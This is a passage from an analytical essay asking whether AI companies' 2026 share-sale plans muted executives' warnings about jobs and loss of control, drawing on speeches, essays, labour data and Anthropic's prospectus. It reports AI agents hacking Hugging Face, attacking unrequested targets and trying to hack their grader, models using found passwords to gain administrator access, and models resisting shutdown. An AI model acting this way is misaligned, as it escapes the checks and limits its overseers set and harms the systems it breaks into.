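Amodei's next statement is even harder to explain as a response to commercial pressure. Within ten days of the disclosure, he returned to his darker view in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss whatever anyone did, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In a footnote, he doubted that the Jevons paradox would keep up with AI, though he had offered it to the bankers a month earlier. He also suggested that governments might need to fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies", a proposal that Bloomberg Law put in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). A chief executive trying to reassure future shareholders would be unlikely to propose taxing his own company so soon after the disclosure.

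Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework alongside the essay, with plans for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and higher. The middle case is the low end of Amodei's 2025 forecast. Anthropic said that at that level it would support rules to slow the pace at which firms displace workers, as long as the rules applied to everyone. Such rules could reduce Anthropic's sales, but it promised to support them only if unemployment rose that far.

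In July, Anthropic published a more reassuring view, written by its head of economics, Peter McCrory, rather than by Amodei. McCrory argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and he did not expect it to cause a noticeable one within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, saw a sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. The two views can be reconciled, since McCrory was describing the present and the next year while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Still, shareholders could take comfort from McCrory's view while legislators cited Amodei's.

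### Who blamed the IPOs

On the day of Altman's interview, Rogelberg wrote that the two men were walking back their prophecies "as they eye blockbuster IPOs" and noted that both companies might be worth about $1 trillion. Her evidence was the timing, and she cited no banker, employee or document connecting the remarks to a share sale.

Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* also pointed to the timing and mentioned growing public hostility to AI. It quoted Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communications, on why AI executives talk as they do. "It's part fundraising," he said, and probably partly ego. This does little to explain the softer line, because a forecast that AI will replace millions of workers could be fundraising too. Investors know that an employer who no longer needs half of its junior staff can pay a lot for the software that replaced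 them. The IPOs can explain the softer line only if investors feared a political backlash more than they liked the prospect of those sales.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not clearly moving together. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described them as splitting into opposing camps. In the same week as Altman's interview, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale". Anthropic disclosed its filing only days later.

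Bankers also had reasons to prefer a softer message. Dimon and Comyn both employ many of the kind of office workers Amodei had warned about, and Commonwealth Bank had already announced that AI was replacing some of its jobs. Such employers can more easily introduce a tool that makes staff more productive than one whose maker says it will put them out of work. Neither Dimon nor Comyn is known to have asked for a softer message, but Altman and Amodei would have understood without being told that the banks preferred one.

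### What the labour data showed

Altman's own explanation was that the job losses had not arrived. Most of the national evidence that May supported this. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effects on American jobs, had found no meaningful change through March 2026 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Unemployment had risen since 2023, but Axios cited Stanford researchers who found that most of the rise was in the sectors least exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees. Graduates are considerably more exposed to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

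The evidence on young workers was less comforting, and Amodei's forecast had been about entry-level jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford had found that employment among early-career workers in highly exposed jobs fell 13% relative to other workers (Fortune (2026)). By May the figure was 16% for people aged 22 to 25, measured from late 2022, according to JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles*. Employment of older workers held steady or grew in the occupations singled out by SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. One would expect this pattern if AI were starting to do junior employees' work, but it doesn't prove that AI was responsible. The declines are also far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

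The data gave both men an honest reason to sound calmer about the economy as a whole, and a weaker one for entry-level work. But the data don't explain the timing very well, because Lightcap had already reported in June 2025 no evidence of wholesale replacement, and Yale's researchers had found little effect since ChatGPT appeared. CEPR (2026), an economic research centre in Washington, reported stronger job growth and slightly lower unemployment in 2026, but that is a modest reason to go from a "painful adjustment" in March to "delighted to be wrong" in May.

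Amodei's forecast had not yet come due when he spoke in New York. He had given a range of one to five years, and the first year still had three weeks left. Unemployment was not rising fast enough to reach 10% by 2030, which would take more than a percentage point a year, but he had never said the rise would be steady.

### A hostile public

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job* treated Altman's remarks as crisis management for an angry public. Lichtenberg offered a similar reading of Amodei's remarks on 5 May. He thought either Amodei had really changed his view or the warnings had become too damaging socially and politically while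 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

The companies may instead have wanted to calm the public, which a company with no plans to list its shares would also have reason to do. This explanation fits Altman's change between March and May at least as well as the one about IPOs. But the two are hard to separate, because investors also worry about boycotts, new taxes and towns that refuse to host data centres. Amodei said he wanted no part of an effort to calm the public. In his June essay, he rejected the popular industry idea that AI needed "better marketing" and wrote that people were worried because the risks were real.

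### From jobs to control

A forecast about jobs can be checked within months, because the US government publishes a monthly unemployment rate that anyone can compare with Amodei's forecast of 10–20%. An executive who sticks to a failing forecast will eventually look foolish, so such a forecast is not quite cheap talk in Farrell and Gibbons' sense. No monthly figure measures how close people are to losing control of AI. Warnings about that loss of control concern systems more capable than today's, so both believers and sceptics would more or less expect a year without a disaster.

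An executive can cite good news when he softens a warning about jobs, but has much less to cite when he softens one about losing control of AI. He could point to safety tests or a better training method, but outsiders would find these harder to judge than an unemployment rate. If Altman or Amodei had dropped the subject of runaway AI in May 2026, there would have been fewer alternatives to the commercial explanation. As far as the press reports show, neither man dropped that subject or any other warning about catastrophe at these two events, because neither event was about catastrophe.

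Job losses and a loss of control over AI would also affect customers differently. A bank that replaces its junior analysts with AI saves their salaries, and most of the harm falls on the analysts. The bank would gain nothing if its supplier lost control of an AI system. Customers' reactions to warnings about job losses are therefore a poor guide to how they would react to warnings about losing control.

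At the New York event, the interviewer also asked Amodei about cyberattacks. He called the risks "very real" and told the bankers that Anthropic's Mythos model had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, most of them still unfixed. In *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber ‘freakout’ is warranted*, Lichtenberg (2026) thought Amodei had avoided saying whether the alarm was justified, and found him less definite about unemployment than he had been in 2025. Even so, Amodei gave customers alarming figures about a danger they could pay Anthropic to help them with. Loss of control is harder to raise with them because the danger would come from the product itself.

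## Warnings during preparations to list, June to September 2026

On 4 June 2026, three days after Anthropic disclosed its confidential filing for an IPO, its co-founder Jack Clark called for a way to slow AI down in case people began to lose control of it. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI gave stronger warnings that summer as both companies prepared to sell shares, which is when they should have been quietest if the need for capital makes executives go quiet.

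### The call for a brake pedal

Clark made the call in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post he wrote with Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The post is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. They reported that Anthropic was handing a growing share of its development work to AI. They wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the forecast was that it could happen within two years.

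This matters for loss of control because people correct an AI system mostly while they are building it. If AI does the building, a flaw in one model could pass into the next before anyone notices. In *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, Isidore (2026) summed up the message as a choice between building a "brake pedal" and risking the loss of control. According to Quartz (2026), Clark told CNN that evening that he had a gas pedal and no brake.

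He and Favaro asked only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but the headlines went further. Isidore's reported a call for a "global freeze", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, said Anthropic was urging a global pause. An investor who read only the headlines would have thought the company wanted to stop the work that justified its price.

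*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) discussed the post alongside Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, and Fudan University remarked on how soon the post followed the filing. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, but it is even harder to square with the view that commercial pressure softens executives' warnings, because the company was telling the public that development might have to stop just as it was about to ask them for money to build larger models.

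Anthropic also had a reasonable excuse for saying nothing. During the quiet period before an IPO, US securities law restricts what a company may say outside its prospectus. Anthropic's notice of the filing was two short paragraphs long and gave no price or number of shares. Clark and Favaro's post shows that the company did not think these rules stopped it from talking about danger.

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recalls that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, treats the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its share sale. Amodei now knew that the government could stop Anthropic's sales, but he still asked it for more rules in September.

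### The Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation

By August, people in the industry were discussing a public letter that asked developers to prepare to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Then, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Worse, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the investigation found that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the hack.

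OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a statement that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Sloan (2026) quoted the statement in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September.

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post with a count of 172 million views. Coxon said that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that executives, if anything, toned it down for the press.

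### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because it would have given researchers more time with models too weak to teach them much about alignment. By 2026, he thought the models were dangerous enough to need studying and capable enough for researchers to learn from them.

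Both of his reasons for changing his mind concern loss of control. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

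The incident did little damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

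His wording was stronger in September than in January, when he had called misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability. In September he described a particular disaster, said it might be possible within a year, and listed losing control first among AI's risks, ahead of misuse and economic disruption.

His proposals were milder than his description of the danger. "Pacing" meant that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. It did not mean halting training or technical progress.

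| Step | Who has to act | What Amodei asks for | Does Anthropic start alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | All leading AI companies, with governments requiring it | Outside evaluators with employee-like access, who check safety practices and report incidents | Yes |
| Democratic coordination | AI companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law stands in the way | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No |
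| Global coordination | The US and other democratic governments | An attempt to agree with authoritarian governments, with attention to how anyone would verify it | No |

Only the step about evaluators committed Anthropic to anything immediately, and that step alone would not slow the company down. This fits the scaling policy Anthropic adopted in February, under which it does not promise to delay a dangerous model while a close rival is careless. Amodei was asking others to help create the conditions under which Anthropic would wait.

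Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the evaluators would achieve much. He argued that banks tolerate government supervisors in their offices because the law makes them, and that evaluators who sit beside far better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei did ask governments to require such access at the other companies, which partly answers this objection, but his request leaves open who would pay the evaluators and how much. Karpf believed Amodei was sincere but thought Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

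Other executives agreed with Amodei within a day. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman and Elon Musk both backed his call to slow down, and Parekh adds Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Musk backed it even though SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI, had already sold shares to the public, and its shareholders could sell the next morning. However, he had not observed the moratorium he called for in 2023.

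The best-known dissenter was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay. Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train AI models, and it would lose orders in a slowdown. If the commercial explanation is right, a supplier would be expected to take his position.

### Why OpenAI put off its IPO

On Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that, because of worries about safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he ruled out listing in 2026 and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment. Altman had also told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, so he gave employees and prospective investors much the same message.

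The *New York Times* had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 IPO when Altman said he was putting off the largest payday in the company's history because AI had become too dangerous. The newspaper gave SpaceX's IPO as a main consideration. SpaceX raised $85 billion, and its shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the news.

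Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, describes three explanations for the delay: valuation, readiness and safety. The readiness explanation came partly from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, who told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Stan concludes that the delay was not decided that week, but that the safety explanation could still be true.

In June OpenAI was only considering delaying its listing, and Friar's "or sooner" left open a listing in 2026, which Altman ruled out in September. Safety concerns may therefore have settled a decision that OpenAI had already partly made for financial reasons.

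The three reasons also overlap. OpenAI would have had to describe the Hugging Face incident in its prospectus, and investors reading about it during a public alarm might well have offered less for the shares. So "an ill-advised moment" could mean that OpenAI needed time to make its models safer, or that the shares would sell for less until the alarm subsided. Altman's explanation to Fortune, that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", favours the first reading.

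This argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI already had shareholders. The conditions that the two attorneys general obtained in 2025 require its directors to ignore those shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety, and a listing would not in itself remove that duty. But a listing would add a share price that moves within minutes of every incident, which directors might reasonably want to avoid while deciding whether to hold back a model.

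OpenAI's later fundraising makes it more plausible that the company had a reason other than price for waiting to list. Late in 2026 it reportedly sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, then cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Even the lower valuation is well above the $1 trillion that Altman was said to want in June, so any obstacle that price had posed to listing had shrunk.

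However, OpenAI asked for at least a third less money than it first wanted, at a price at least a tenth lower. It evidently had difficulty raising capital on the terms it preferred, and a public offering would probably have met some of the same resistance. The private round also let it postpone the IPO without running short of cash. The board's papers could show whether anyone cited safety as a reason for delay before the Hugging Face incident. Without them, the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety.

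### Anthropic considers a new model

A week after Amodei's essay, Reuters cited three unnamed sources as saying that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic faced commercial pressure from OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the model soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some prospective investors told Reuters they were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led in selling to businesses. Others were less worried. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI, and large companies take a long time to change suppliers.

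Reuters did not report that Anthropic meant to develop its models any faster, and the essay had ruled out a halt. One source said the company was evaluating the new model's safety as part of its decision. Even so, people who had just read in the essay that the industry must slow down would not have expected Anthropic to be considering a launch because a competitor was winning customers, and critics could easily call this hypocrisy.

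Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping to improve them. The data covered mid-August to late October, mostly after the essay appeared. They show no sign that Anthropic slowed down unilaterally, which Amodei had not promised to do.

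As with the promise to pause, competition seems to have affected what Anthropic did more than what Amodei said.

### Three replies

Amodei gave his loudest warning voluntarily, two months before his company sold shares to the public. This is nearly the strongest possible evidence against the commercial explanation, but defenders of that explanation can still reply in several ways.

One reply is that investors were no longer the most important audience. A very large number of people had seen Coxon's post, and Anthropic's own staff were presumably asking whether he was right. In the worked example, a warning earned 3 units of trust and cost a fully exposed company 5, for a net loss of 2. If alarm among staff and the public doubles the trust to 6, the same company gains 1 by warning. The cost would also fall, because customers who had already read Coxon's post learned less from Amodei's essay.

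This reply explains well why the warnings grew stronger between June and September, but not why they began. Clark asked for a brake pedal before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, and Pachocki's statement also came before the resignation. The reply also assumes that executives were responding to other people's alarm, when the same events could have alarmed them directly. Amodei said his reasons were faster progress and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and he was well placed to know about both. Finally, a theory in which executives please whichever audience is loudest no longer predicts that commercial pressure will make them quiet.

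A more cynical reply is that a company risks very little by asking everyone to slow down. Nothing changes if nobody agrees, and if everyone does, the companies keep their places, with Anthropic first by revenue. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. A warning that AI may soon build itself also suits a company that, as he notes, was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

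I find this persuasive about the proposals and less so about the warning. Amodei could have called for common standards without telling future shareholders that AI like his might take over the internet within a year. Investors also had reason to take a slowdown seriously, since it would reduce the growth they were paying for. *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) reported that chip stocks lost 5.9% in one session as the executives backed the idea, although share prices can fall for many reasons. Opening the company to evaluators also had a downside. Anthropic invited METR in, and two weeks before its IPO the Associated Press reported METR's finding that the company was speeding up.

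Amodei went further in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". By late October Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year, or roughly $9 billion every six weeks. If the delay lost the company even 5% of six weeks' sales, it would cost about $460 million. Amodei was now backing his words with a costly action, but he did so after the share sale, so the delay doesn't show that he would have accepted the same cost while he still needed the public's money.

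The delay counts against the idea that the September essay was advertising for the IPO. Amodei had sold the shares by then and could have dropped the subject. Instead, he wrote again about losing control of models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and set out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei still felt obliged to open with AI's great potential, so the essay was not written only to alarm.

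The remaining reply is that executives can cite safety to hide a financial reason. This fits Altman well, since OpenAI had been considering a delay for months because of price. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present concerns. She pointed out that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and that their exit now looked far off. The reply does not fit Amodei, who was moving towards an IPO, not delaying one.

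Even Altman's choice of excuse suggests that he did not think talk of danger frightened investors. Companies often postpone share sales because of bad markets, and the markets that September were choppy enough that he could have believably blamed them and not mentioned safety.

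## Anthropic's prospectus and share sale, October to November 2026

Amodei chose to write his September essay and decided what it said. Anthropic had less freedom with the prospectus it published six weeks later, on 26 October 2026, because the law largely dictates which subjects a prospectus covers.

### Disclosure and the quiet period

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a company to discuss the material factors that make buying its shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. A small chance of an enormous harm can therefore be material, so Anthropic's lawyers could not safely leave out the risk of human extinction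 just because they thought it unlikely.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 can make it far more expensive for a company to omit a warning than to include one. If the company leaves out a material fact that it had to disclose, people who bought the shares can sue it, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Anthropic eventually sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose it had not disclosed a serious accident, and the price fell to $50 when the news came out. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all, minus whatever part of the fall Anthropic could show had another cause.

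The quiet period pushes the other way. Lawyers use the name for several restrictions under the same Act, which change as the sale approaches.

| Stage | Dates for Anthropic | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October | Announce a planned sale in a few permitted facts; sound out large investors privately |
| Between filing and sale | 26 October to 18 November | Pitch the shares in meetings; in writing, rely on the prospectus, with a few regulated exceptions |
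| After the sale | From 19 November | Speak more freely, though dealers must supply the prospectus for another 25 days and companies usually stay cautious |

In its June announcement, Anthropic cited Rule 135, which lets a company say that it plans an offering and little else. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to cover publicity that raises interest in a company without mentioning its shares. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus, where the founders' remarks carried the same legal liability as the financial statements.

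These limits restrict promotion more than warnings. An essay promising that Claude would cure cancer and earn trillions would have worried Anthropic's lawyers more that summer than one about losing control of AI. Securities law may therefore partly explain some of the gloom in the company's public statements between June and November. Amodei still spoke publicly, though saying nothing would have been safest.

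In Farrell and Gibbons' model, an executive who faces both nervous customers and worried researchers may do best by keeping quiet. Under Section 11, however, a company can be liable for material omissions from its prospectus, which makes the document a useful test of what the company will admit when silence carries a legal risk. Before the filing, the website The State of AI similarly argued that existential risk had for five years been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign what they wrote.

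The test is less independent of executives' speeches than it looks, though. Amodei had already written in a public essay that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year. If Anthropic had then left runaway AI out of its prospectus, shareholders suing the company could have cited the essay as evidence that it had omitted a risk it knew about.

### What Anthropic told investors

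Business journalists had been looking forward to the prospectus's section on risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and suggested its own wording. By late September, Reuters had seen an early version of the prospectus with about 80 pages on risk, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026).

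The risk factors section had grown by the time Anthropic filed. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

The length of Anthropic's risk factors doesn't show how much the company wrote about losing control of AI. The 93 pages also cover slowing revenue, scarce computing power, opposition to data centres and the loss of key staff. Quantinuum's risk factors run to 50,400 words, though the quantum computers it makes are not known as a threat to humanity.

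The wording is more informative. The table draws on Mills, on Nolan, and on Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | No |
| Loss of control | Misaligned models at work inside the company could end up "operating outside of our intended controls" | Described as a possibility |
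| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | In part |
| Shutdown | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down | Yes |
| Break-ins | Four of Anthropic's models got into outsiders' real computer systems during security tests | Yes |
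| Insurance | "No single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe | No |
| Politics | Executives' statements have drawn criticism from "influential political figures" | Yes |

The last column matters legally. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a lawsuit accusing Facebook of describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. Anthropic therefore had good reason to describe the break-ins in detail. In one, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

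The passage in the prospectus closest to loss of control concerns Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in this internal use could undermine that work and put vulnerabilities into "the training of future models". Clark had described much the same danger in a blog post in June, but the prospectus was a document that investors could sue over.

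A week later, Anthropic made the warning more urgent. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment to the filing, dated 2 November, included a new sentence about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates indicated it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, a threshold that brings extra safety requirements. It disclosed this before setting a price range for its shares, which suggests it was not trying to stop investors from thinking about AI that builds its successors. Some investors, though, will have read the sentence as a promise of better products sooner.

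The passages on politics are the most relevant to the commercial explanation, because in them Anthropic told investors that its own warnings could cost it money. It wrote that its positions on AI safety and regulation could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Stanciuc, the possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with visas for staff. Anthropic also thought it might face enforcement that similar rivals would escape. Stanciuc notes that President Trump, whom the filing does not name, had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, highlights Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

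Executives rarely put in writing the harm that their own candour may do to their company. Anthropic's executives did so here under legal liability, and added that the company expected to keep speaking out. This is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of danger is simply good advertising, since a company would have no reason to list free and effective advertising among its risks. However, the harms described come from politicians and courts. The commercial explanation requires that the warnings had driven away customers or investors, and none of these passages suggests that they had.

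### The cover, the founders' letter and the business plan

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as a virtue of the company rather than a problem with its product. It gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect most of the directors. It then refers readers to page 26 for the risks.

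The founders mention danger in their letter to shareholders, but gently. Ortutay quotes them as writing that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits and avoid the dangers. "Used for ill" describes what people might do with AI, so a reader could accept the sentence without considering that an AI system might act on its own.

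The founders also reminded investors of a decision that had cost them money. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Anthropic had kept Claude from the public for fear of starting a race, which OpenAI then started anyway. *The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* (Singh, 2026) reports that the founders told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again. This is a stronger signal than a general remark about AI's dangers, because it warns shareholders that the company might give up a lead in the market. It was also easier to write in 2026, after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, than it would have been while Anthropic was behind.

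Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI until the process largely runs itself. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet in the risk factors, as Ortutay reports, the company warns investors that this same growing use of AI in its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

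The company admitted the conflict in general terms. It told investors that its success depends on having the best models and, in a passage Mills quotes, that the models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. An investor who reads the whole document can work out the connection between these statements, but many read only the letter and the financial tables, which would give them the impression of a careful company in a fast-growing market.

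### Extraordinary or understated?

Reporters mostly found the warnings astonishing. Mills called them the wildest IPO risk factors in history and thought no company in modern times had gone to such "existential extremes". Nolan made much the same claim but qualified it with "perhaps". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the disclosures "unusually exhaustive".

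Mowshowitz read the filing closely and had nearly the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business risk. In his view, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He concluded that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", as well as its own willingness to pay for safety.

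The complaint about grammar is stronger than it sounds. In the sentence that made the headlines, Anthropic reports a concern, which it says exists "within our organization" too, that advanced AI poses existential risks, especially if systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized" or left to act largely on their own. The sentence leaves out who would do these things. Misuse and weaponisation suggest terrorists and hostile states, but those who let AI systems act with a high degree of autonomy include Anthropic's customers and, as its remarks about Claude's research make clear, Anthropic itself.

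NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors it could not assure them that "constraints we impose will not be circumvented". NPR took this as an acknowledgement that the company might lose control of its models. But the passive verb leaves out who would do the circumventing, so the statement could equally mean that hackers might get round restrictions on who may use the models.

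NPR also quotes a version of the headline warning from a later amendment, in which the risks are "to society" instead of "to humanity" and arise if companies do not develop AI responsibly. The document is very repetitive, and both sentences may have been in it from the beginning, so the difference is not clear evidence that lawyers softened the text as the sale approached.

Some of what Mowshowitz dislikes is unavoidable in a prospectus. A company can't describe human extinction in the past tense when it hasn't happened, and Item 105 requires companies to explain how a danger would affect the investment, so every catastrophe is presented as a business problem. Anthropic warned, for example, that an AI accident at any leading company could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects to this framing for a different reason. He says a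 prospectus counts harm to the public only when it might cost shareholders money, and he wants companies to file a second document on the harm their products could do to everyone else.

The form of a prospectus does not fully explain the wording, though. The rules allow a company to write "we believe our models could escape our control", and Anthropic's leaders wrote similar things elsewhere. Mowshowitz's criticism of the tone is stronger than his criticism of the content, because models that conceal their objectives, resist being shut down and might sabotage safety research are hardly prosaic. He published his comments on 28 October, five days before Anthropic added its sentence about imminent acceleration.

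Readers disagreed about the filing largely because they compared it with different things. Reporters compared it with other companies' prospectuses, which contain nothing like it, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say. The filing was mild by that second standard, since a sentence about concerns that exist within an organisation is much weaker than the disaster Amodei had described in September.

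Mowshowitz found very little in Anthropic's position on slowing down that would worry investors. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, but Anthropic would do the rest of "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry did. This matches Amodei's essay and the scaling policy Anthropic had adopted in February. Shareholders therefore had no general promise that the company would give up sales while its rivals kept going.

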